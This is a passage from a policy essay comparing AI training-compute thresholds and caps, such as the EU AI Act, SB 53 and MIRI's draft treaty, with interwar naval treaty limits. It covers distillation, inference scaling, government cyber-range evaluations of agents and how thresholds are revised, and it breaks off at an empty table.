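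Models trained before the cap would remain, and distilling them into new models would shorten the time the cap delays a capability. At an efficiency gain of 3x a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP delays a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP by about 4.2 years. If distillation from an existing model cuts the compute needed by a further 2.5x, the delay falls to 3.4 years, and if it cuts it by 10x, to 2.1 years. Measured efficiency gains may already include some distillation, in which case these two estimates count it twice. The savings would end once new models had learned what they could from the old ones.

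Governments could try to restrict existing models as well. Anthropic's own early estimate is that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. Such safeguards don't work on models that people run themselves. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, was trained with almost forty times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. In the 1920s a navy could see whether a rival had scrapped its surplus battleships, but nobody can confirm that every copy of a downloaded file has been deleted. The drafters of a compute cap would therefore have to assume that today's open models will stay available for distillation.

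## Allowing for capability added after training

The 1922 treaty stopped the five navies from replacing most of their battleships for years, so they rebuilt the ones they had. The drafters had foreseen this and included a rule to limit it. Developers under a compute cap could similarly get more capability from models they had already trained, mainly by using more computation each time a model runs. The training thresholds now in law do not count that computation.

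### Rebuilding old battleships

Under the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a navy could reconstruct a capital ship or carrier only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. It could thicken the decks against bombs and add bulges, torpedo defences on the outside of the hull. These additions could raise the displacement by at most 3,000 tons, or about 11% for a 27,500-ton ship. The navy could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. As exceptions, France and Italy could add armour and fit larger guns, and Britain could finish work it had already begun on the battlecruiser *Renown*.

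This rule did not mention gun elevation. Thirteen American battleships could fire only about 20,000 yards because their guns did not point high enough, while aircraft could now spot shells landing more than 30,000 yards away. In 1923 the US Navy wanted to alter all thirteen. Secretary of State Hughes did not think the treaty forbade it, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press (1923), but he expected other countries to do the same. Britain told the United States and Japan that such a change would breach the treaty (Hansard, 1924). *The American Navy* (Reuters, 1925) reported that Japan considered the change minor and therefore legal, and that Hughes agreed.

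The two governments also disagreed about whether Britain had already raised the guns on many of its ships. Hughes had claimed that it had, and later explained that he had relied on information from the US Navy Department, but the British government denied doing so (New Zealand Herald, 1923). The rumour recurred, and the US government was still denying it in January 1928, according to the Wairarapa Daily Times' *British Navy* (1928).

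Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur told Congress in 1925 that British guns outranged American ones by about 1,500 yards and that British ships were about two knots faster. He still considered the fleets equal in the treaty's sense, because the 5:5:3 ratio applied to tonnage. For budget reasons, he declined to recommend increasing the guns' elevation, but the navy did so on several ships when it rebuilt them from 1927.

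Japan began rebuilding its capital ships in 1924 with *Haruna*, a battlecruiser completed in 1915. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, the treaty kept Japan from improving the ship's propulsion, so the extra protection reduced its speed from 27.5 knots to about 26. In London in 1930, the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive work. Japan then rebuilt *Haruna* again, this time with new engines.

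| *Haruna* | As built | After both reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 27,500 tons | About 31,600 tons |
| Main guns | Eight 14-inch | Eight 14-inch |
| Greatest range of main guns | 27,000 yards | 38,800 yards |
| Engine power | 64,000 horsepower | 136,000 horsepower |
| Speed | 27.5 knots | 30.5 knots |
| Thickest side armour | 8 inches | 8 inches |

The ship gained about 15% in weight, 44% in gun range and more than 110% in engine power. The increase of about 4,100 tons exceeded the treaty's allowance, although the two displacement figures follow different measuring rules. Counting Japan's battleships and their guns would not have revealed these changes.

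The old design still limited what the navy could add. Osprey Publishing doubts that bulges and extra plates made these ships much safer. In November 1942 American cruisers crippled *Haruna*'s sister ship *Hiei*, and a new American battleship sank another, *Kirishima*. Both had been rebuilt but still had much thinner armour than modern battleships.

### Using more computation when a model runs

A language model uses more inference compute when it writes more tokens, and the simplest way to make it write more is to let it reason at length before it answers. It can then break a problem into steps, correct mistakes and try other approaches. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to work this way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that on some science and mathematics tests, reasoning models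 matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute.

Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked. It's easy to recognise a program that passes its tests or a break-in that yields a password, but much harder to recognise a good business plan. The 87% figure is also too high because it assumes the attempts are independent, and a model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it on most attempts.

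Agents use even more computation. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, search files or use a web browser. The software feeds each result back to the model, which generates the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A long task can take tens of millions of tokens.

### Ord's two arguments

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that these methods threaten training-compute thresholds. He revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

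He first argues that developers and users can make up for less training with more inference. As a rule of thumb, he treats each extra order of magnitude of inference compute as worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute.

Suppose someone trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the model would perform like one above all the thresholds now in law.

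The total compute depends on how many tasks need the extra inference. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and inference takes two, so the full training run takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP and an answer takes 2 × 10^15. A company could give 30 billion ordinary answers before inference used as much compute as training. One answer with 10,000 times the usual inference takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about a three-millionth of the training compute. A group with one important problem could afford that, though no company could afford it for every customer.

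Capability gained through extra inference affects which dangers a training limit can prevent. If a model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so the new ability can't spread through the economy immediately. But Ord points out that someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need good performance on only a few tasks. More models would then be capable enough to be dangerous.

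Ord became less pessimistic over the year. In February he wrote that greater use of inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds, and in October that it would "potentially undermine" such governance. In the later version he noted that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable models would probably still be those with the most training.

Ord also argues that developers can make the gains from inference permanent. They would have a model produce better answers by reasoning at length, then train a successor of similar size to give such answers directly. The successor would start from a higher level and could produce even better answers by reasoning at length itself. Researchers call this cycle iterated distillation and amplification.

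AlphaGo Zero, the program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, shows how it works:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program consults the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produces better moves than the network finds alone.
3. Two copies play 25,000 games using this search.
4. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
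5. The cycle repeats with the improved network.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and trained for 40 days, over 29 million games. The network alone was then rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. With search, it was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

It's less clear that this method would work for language models. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game produces a reliable training signal. Mathematics and programming offer a similar signal, but most writing and planning do not. Ord warns that the gains could stop after a few rounds or require a larger model each time. As of October 2025, he had not seen a laboratory use the method successfully on a language model.

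These cycles would count towards the EU's threshold, which includes synthetic data generation, but perhaps not under a rule worded like California's. Ord also worries that a company could improve a model for internal use without anyone outside the company knowing, because he reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only when a model goes on the market. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference.

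### How much inference replaces training

In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's arguments on public data, combining benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

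Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. The study's main finding is that models trained with one order of magnitude less compute need about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to reach the same score. The figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. But those token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so on the study's own data, making up for less training takes somewhat less extra inference than it reports.

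Earlier estimates were similar. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference could cut the training compute needed by about a factor of ten. They also found that, beyond some point, more inference or more training helps little without the other.

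| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces ten times the training |
|---|---|
| Jones | About 15x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10x to 100x |
| Ord's rule of thumb | About 27x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | About 25x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | About 14x |

The study measured tokens, but a larger model uses more computation per token. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model in the GPQA example would then write 14.4 times as many tokens but use only about 4.5 times as many operations. Ruiloba Portilla lists the imprecision of token counts among the study's limitations, along with large errors in the estimates of training compute for closed models.

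For models released in each half-year the study examined, using more tokens at inference brought diminishing returns. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but the rate of improvement per token showed no consistent trend. The diminishing returns are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem, because a score can't exceed 100%. The curve has to flatten as models approach full marks, even if they could still improve on harder problems. The study also left out the method of having a model attempt a problem repeatedly and selecting among the answers.

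Inference worked better as a substitute for training on some tests than on others. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison uses only a low and a high reasoning setting, so the exact ratios are not reliable. Still, the larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that inference is a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point in the conclusion that substitution works best on hard tasks, but the study's results suggest the opposite.

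Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence for Ord's argument about retraining. Developers are making models smaller relative to their training compute, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index fell by a median of 73x a year, though other ways of averaging gave figures from 27x to 32,000x. Cheap inference makes it easier to produce training data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on that data would keep improving.

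Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the study during a fellowship at MIRI with Barnett as mentor, concludes that training thresholds are still useful. MIRI's draft treaty relies on limits to training compute, but the post says it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. It also lists the data and scripts behind each graph, so others can check the work.

### Long tasks with large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has studied tasks much longer than exam questions. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. In March 2026 the institute published results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

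Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the institute saw no plateau. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, so each extra token helped less, but an attacker with enough money could continue to make progress. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The ranges had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to break into.

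Better models mattered more than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. If GPT-4o gained one step for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about 100 million times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6. This suggests that no realistic amount of inference can turn a weak model into a leading one on this kind of task. It doesn't show how much of the gap a compute cap would have prevented, because the two models differ in training methods as well as compute.

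Inference could still make a cap much less durable. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training today will fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years. If a group can use 100 times the usual inference compute on the tasks it cares about, by Ord's rule this is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of 25. Efficiency gains then have to supply only the remaining factor of four, which takes about 1.3 years. The delay would be longer for tasks where inference is a poor substitute for training.

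### Rules that could cover inference

The EU's threshold does not count inference compute, but the EU takes some account of it once a model is covered. Ord notes that the Code of Practice, which details what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models, tells developers to consider inference compute. The American chip rule of November 2026 also affects inference.

A legislature could add inference compute to the training total. Ord objects that the threshold would then regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

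Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning, but objects that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover far more models now than when he first suggested it. Nearly all leading developers train their models to reason, so the lower figure would in effect become the main threshold.

Another option is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this because the Commission can already designate models by their capabilities, but he thinks SB 53 doesn't allow it. The cyber ranges suggest that such tests could miss some capabilities. If performance is still rising at 100 million tokens, a model that fails with that budget might succeed with a billion.

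Governments could instead regulate the companies that run models for customers. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology that major providers already sell. The table gives some examples.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in each request | In use | Depends on the provider's own records |
| Identify customers and trace their requests | In use | A user can divide work among several accounts |
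| Limit how fast each customer can use a model | In use | Same as above |
| Have secure hardware confirm which model ran | 2 to 3 years | Major providers don't offer it for ordinary model requests |
| Prove mathematically that a stated model produced an answer | 5 to 10 years | Key parts are still missing |
| Measure the energy used by each request | Speculative | No provider offers it |

These ratings are mostly one author's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five. Ansari also warns that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

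None of the 20 methods was adequate against a government that runs the models itself. A domestic regulator can order a cloud company to keep records and suspend suspicious accounts, but a treaty partner would have to trust records that its rival controls. Most of the methods also fail for open models that people run on their own hardware. An international cap on inference would therefore be even harder to verify than a cap on training.

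### Years in dock or a change of settings

Rebuilding a battleship took years. Japan worked on *Fuso* and *Yamashiro* from 1930 to 1935. A ship in dock could not fight, foreign attachés could see it, and other governments had time to protest or start work on their own ships. By contrast, a user can increase a model's token budget 100-fold within a day, often by changing a setting or renting more chips, and the data centre looks the same from outside. A better way to use inference can also improve every copy of a model at once, including copies that people downloaded before a treaty took effect.

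The gun-elevation dispute is the closest naval parallel, because a navy could extend a ship's range without changing its calibre and with little effect on its weight. The change was also hard to check from a distance, which helps explain why the rumour about British guns lasted for five years. But once a navy had increased a gun's maximum elevation, it kept the extra range without spending more. Extra inference costs money and uses chip time on every task, so a limit on a country's chips would also limit how many difficult tasks its models could attempt at once.

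## Setting the number and revising it

Whoever sets a limit risks setting it too high or too low. A high limit affects few projects, so it is easy to accept, but better methods soon let developers build worrying models beneath it. A low limit lasts longer but catches many harmless models, which adds to the regulator's work and weakens political support for the rule. The number of AI models affected rises quickly as the limit falls. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 above 10^23 FLOP.

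### Thresholds set by the largest models of 2023

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for Google's then-new Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and about 10^25 for Inflection-2, which came from a smaller American company. The threshold was therefore just below the training compute of the strongest models and above that of nearly all others.

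President Biden's October 2023 order set its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations without explaining the choice. The first model above that threshold in Epoch's data is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the order in effect exempted every existing model and covered the next generation.

Both numbers reflect the size of the leading models, and nobody had measured a new danger at either one. This is defensible for a trigger threshold, because regulators know least about the largest models, but anyone setting a cap needs a better reason for the number.

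### MIRI's case for a lower number

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. The table follows *Article IV* of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
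| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, then approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

To get approval for a run in the monitored range, a government would submit all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the treaty's agency supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend its review. The agency could also order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. A two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council could exempt particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

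MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws don't provide an estimate, because they predict a model's loss rather than what it can do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. It therefore prefers a limit well below the training compute of the largest existing models, even though it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

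The 10^24 FLOP cap is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. A 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then be equivalent to 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency, so the cap could allow models as good as those two.

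The lower figures have more practical purposes. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. One H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need more than nine months to reach it. The 10^23 limit applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, which people could continue to use. DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into R1 and its forerunner took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so it would have exceeded this limit if the agency had counted it as one run.

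MIRI concedes that its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble that existing methods can't produce a superintelligence with that much compute. It also concedes that low limits are harder to monitor, because 1,000 chips are much less noticeable than 100,000. The agreement would require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters that small. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the same speed, they would reach the training-compute threshold for monitoring in about a week.

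The draft has two further problems. The first is that distillation can improve an existing model with relatively little compute. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP of extra training, a fifth of the level at which monitoring begins. A similar run would need no approval unless the agreement's separate restrictions on research covered it. The second problem is political, because the cap would forbid companies from training new models on the scale of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download. Legislators would have to accept that loss because of a danger that, by MIRI's own account, models of this size don't yet pose.

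### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch's count of 33 covers models released or announced by mid-2025, and no count of similar quality covers later releases. The forecasts in the table come from two research groups, both of which started from Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on compute and divided it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI projected the largest training run and the number of models near it. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and Epoch's ranges go from a conservative to an aggressive scenario.

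| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

If Epoch AI's central forecast is right, about as many models now exceed the American threshold as exceeded the European one in early 2025. Even the past counts are uncertain, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch estimated the compute of many models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch also listed another 22 models that might be above 10^25.

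The number of models a law covers will differ from these counts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that the AI Act may not cover image and video generators. But the Act can also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecasts leave out.

There is no good evidence that developers keep models below a threshold to avoid its duties. If they did, there would probably be few models just above 10^25 FLOP and many just below it. Epoch's list gives numerical compute estimates for 25 models, and six of them fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, the range a developer could most easily have avoided. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because most of the 25 came out before the EU's duties applied in August 2025 and the estimates are too rough to place a model precisely.

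Developers have also held back from very large runs for reasons unrelated to the law. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. They had some reason for caution, since Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

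### Three naval conferences

The naval powers tried to revise their limits at Geneva in 1927 and at London in 1930 and 1935–36. The Geneva conference was meant to close the gap that the Washington treaty had left for cruisers. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), the United States proposed extending the battleship ratios to smaller ships and limiting cruisers to a total of around 250,000 tons, enough for 25 ships of 10,000 tons. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, which would have totalled 525,000 tons even at 7,500 tons each. It proposed separate classes for heavy and light cruisers, and smaller battleships with 13.5-inch guns, a calibre that only Britain used. Japan mainly wanted a ratio of 70% instead of 60%.

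In a U.S. Naval Institute article, Roger Dingman blames the failure at Geneva partly on poor preparation. Each delegation misjudged what the others would accept, and the heads of government did not stake their reputations on success. Before the talks began, Admiral Hilary Jones had also threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth".

By 1930 the Depression had made savings urgent, and all three governments sent senior politicians to London to restrain the admirals. Splitting cruisers by gun calibre let each side have more of the type it preferred. The United States got three more heavy cruisers than Britain, which got 48,700 more tons of light cruisers.

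Senator David Reed of the United States and Ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira of Japan privately worked out a more elaborate bargain for Japan's share. The bargain allowed Japan almost 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only two-thirds as many heavy cruisers. The United States agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72% of the American strength in that type in 1935. Its share would fall only after another conference had met.

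The Japanese government lost a great deal of support over the compromise. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had to appeal to the emperor to overcome the navy's opposition. Six weeks after he secured final approval, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. Over the next few years, opponents of the treaty pushed its supporters out of the navy's leadership.

The 1930 treaty provided for a new conference in five years. When it met in December 1935, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning equal fleets for the three largest naval powers. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936. Dingman adds that governments had cut warships to save money in 1930 but by then saw shipbuilding as a way to revive their economies.

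### Why the naval limits could only rise

The limits on total tonnage depended on an agreed ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. Once Japan refused any ratio below equality, the United States and Britain would not limit their own total tonnage while Japan built freely, so they gave up those limits and kept the ones on individual ships.

The 1936 treaty lowered the per-ship limits on cruisers, carriers and battleship guns. It also banned new capital ships of 10,000 to 17,500 tons, which Naval Gazing says was meant to stop navies from building improved treaty cruisers and calling them capital ships. The lower limits could last only if countries outside the treaty did not build larger ships.

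The 14-inch gun limit failed first. Britain had proposed it because its designers did not think they could build a balanced, fast battleship with 16-inch guns on 35,000 tons. Japan refused to accept it, so the limit returned to 16 inches in April 1937. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new *King George V* class and kept them to avoid delaying the ships, while the United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns.

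The treaty, whose text is on NavWeaps, made it much easier to raise a limit than to lower one. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits, any signatory that considered its security at risk could notify the others how far it planned to exceed those limits itself. The signatories then had to consult and try to keep the excess small. After three months each could go ahead, whether or not the others agreed. To reduce the size or guns of battleships, the signatories needed a new treaty. Britain was to start consultations in late 1940 for a conference in 1941, but by then it was at war.

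In 1938 the signatories used their right to exceed the limits. Early that year the American, British and French governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused. In June the three signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. The new limit was still far below what Japan was building, although the other governments did not know the ship's true size.

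Once Japan was outside the treaty, the remaining signatories could not offer to lower their own limit in exchange for smaller Japanese ships, so they could only keep their limit or raise it.

### Who can change a compute threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds without a new law. Under Article 51, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it amends them by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. According to the full wording on the website of the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, the Commission must do so when necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". Possible reasons listed in the text include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

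Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral Large 2, a French model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch's estimate, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude it. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission intended to brief the member states on its plans that September.

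The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by December 2026, although it had opportunities, such as when the EU amended the AI Act in July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, those amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. On 16 November the EU's AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities and incidents to an advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A revision would need that kind of evidence, but the review does not commit the Commission to making one.

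| Method | Who decides | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Apparently not used |
| California's annual review | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold relative to the largest training run | Automatic, once a law sets the fraction | Proposal only |
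| Agency with power over a cap | The treaty's technical secretariat, in MIRI's draft | Proposal only |

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which contains the 10^26 figure. The legislature would have to pass any change. President Biden's order required the Commerce Secretary to update its technical conditions regularly, but the figure had not changed when President Trump revoked the order.

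A relative threshold would cover any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of one tenth would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow faster each year. The largest run on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates were above it.

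A relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a developer could not tell whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used, which is often secret. The threshold would also stop covering older capabilities even as they became cheaper to reproduce. GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold by 2025, along with any new model of the same size.

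### Two reasons to call a threshold outdated

In April 2026, Bertuzzi called the EU's threshold outdated. That criticism could justify either raising or lowering it, depending on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few largest models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model with a particular ability has to fall as methods improve.

The table starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and assumes that the largest runs grow fivefold a year and that efficiency improves threefold.

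| Years later | To cover only the largest models | To cover the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years the two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000. If regulators mainly want to examine new capabilities, a trigger threshold can follow the first column, because developers have presumably already tested the older ones. Regulators would then need another rule for small models with known dangers, such as a test of hacking ability. A fixed number achieves neither aim, because each year it covers more models while more models with the original level of ability fall below it.

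### Lowering a compute cap

A cap meant to prevent a particular capability has to follow the second column. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to give the same protection. MIRI chose 10^22 as the lowest cap that would not affect hobbyists.

MIRI's main answer is to stop methods from improving. Its agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and developers in the monitored range could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If this worked, the cap would not have to fall. MIRI suggests that scaling laws might then give more reliable forecasts, in which case the parties might even find they could safely raise the cap. But monitoring would not detect new methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP or in hidden data centres, so the agency would have to guess how much secret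 research had achieved before deciding how far to lower the cap.

The parties could instead agree on a schedule in advance, as the United States did when it delayed its last heavy cruisers. For example, the cap could fall to a third of its level each year unless the parties voted to stop the cuts. This would spare them a new negotiation every year, but they would have to predict how fast efficiency would improve. If they planned for 3x a year and it improved 10x, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would leave the cap 37 times too low and ban many harmless models.

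Each reduction would also make some legal projects illegal. The 1936 treaty avoided this problem by exempting ships that navies had begun before it came into force. MIRI's draft similarly lets people keep using older models. If later reductions included the same exemption, developers would have good reason to finish their largest permitted runs before each reduction took effect. Companies with models just under the current threshold would have the most to lose and would probably lobby hardest against each reduction.

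Mistrust between the parties, however, would create pressure to raise the cap. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese data centre, it would want permission to train larger models, much as the naval powers wanted larger battleships in 1938. The treaty's agency might have to propose a lower cap at the same time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with an executive council of just the United States and China, partly because a small group can change the rules faster. If changes needed both votes, either country could block a reduction by doing nothing. Two years of deadlock would hardly have weakened a tonnage limit, but if training efficiency tripled each year, developers under a compute cap could by then train models that had previously needed nine times the permitted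 compute.

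## Judging whether a crude limit bought time

A limit buys time if a weapon or a capability arrives later than it would have without the limit:

time bought = date of arrival with the limit − date of arrival without it

For the naval treaties, the first date is on record, but the second is a guess about what governments would have built if they had never signed. If a treaty bans a type of ship for fifteen years, but legislatures would have refused to fund it for ten of those years anyway, the treaty bought only five years.

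### Ships scrapped, cancelled and begun

Hughes opened the Washington conference with a list of ships for each navy to give up. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), he offered to scrap 15 American ships under construction and 15 older ones if Britain gave up 23 ships and Japan gave up 17, plus eight it had only planned. Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just completed. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

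*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) puts the final total at 66 capital ships scrapped or cancelled. The table breaks this figure down using the treaty's lists.

| | Older ships | Ships under construction or on order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 11, not counting two converted to carriers | 26 |
| British Empire | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Japan | 10 | 6, counting two converted to carriers | 16 |
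| All three | 45 | 21 | 66 |

The 45 older ships were a small sacrifice. Thirteen of the fifteen American ones were of the type that *Dreadnought* had made obsolete in 1906, and their owners would soon have scrapped most of them even without a treaty. The unfinished ships mattered much more. The American battleship *Washington* was about three-quarters complete when work stopped, and the navy later sank it in weapons tests. Most of the other American hulls were less than 40% complete, and Britain had barely started on its four.

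The next table lists every capital ship that the five signatories laid down from 1922 to 1936, based on the usual construction dates. It also includes Germany, which had not signed.

| Navy | Capital ships laid down, 1922–36 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
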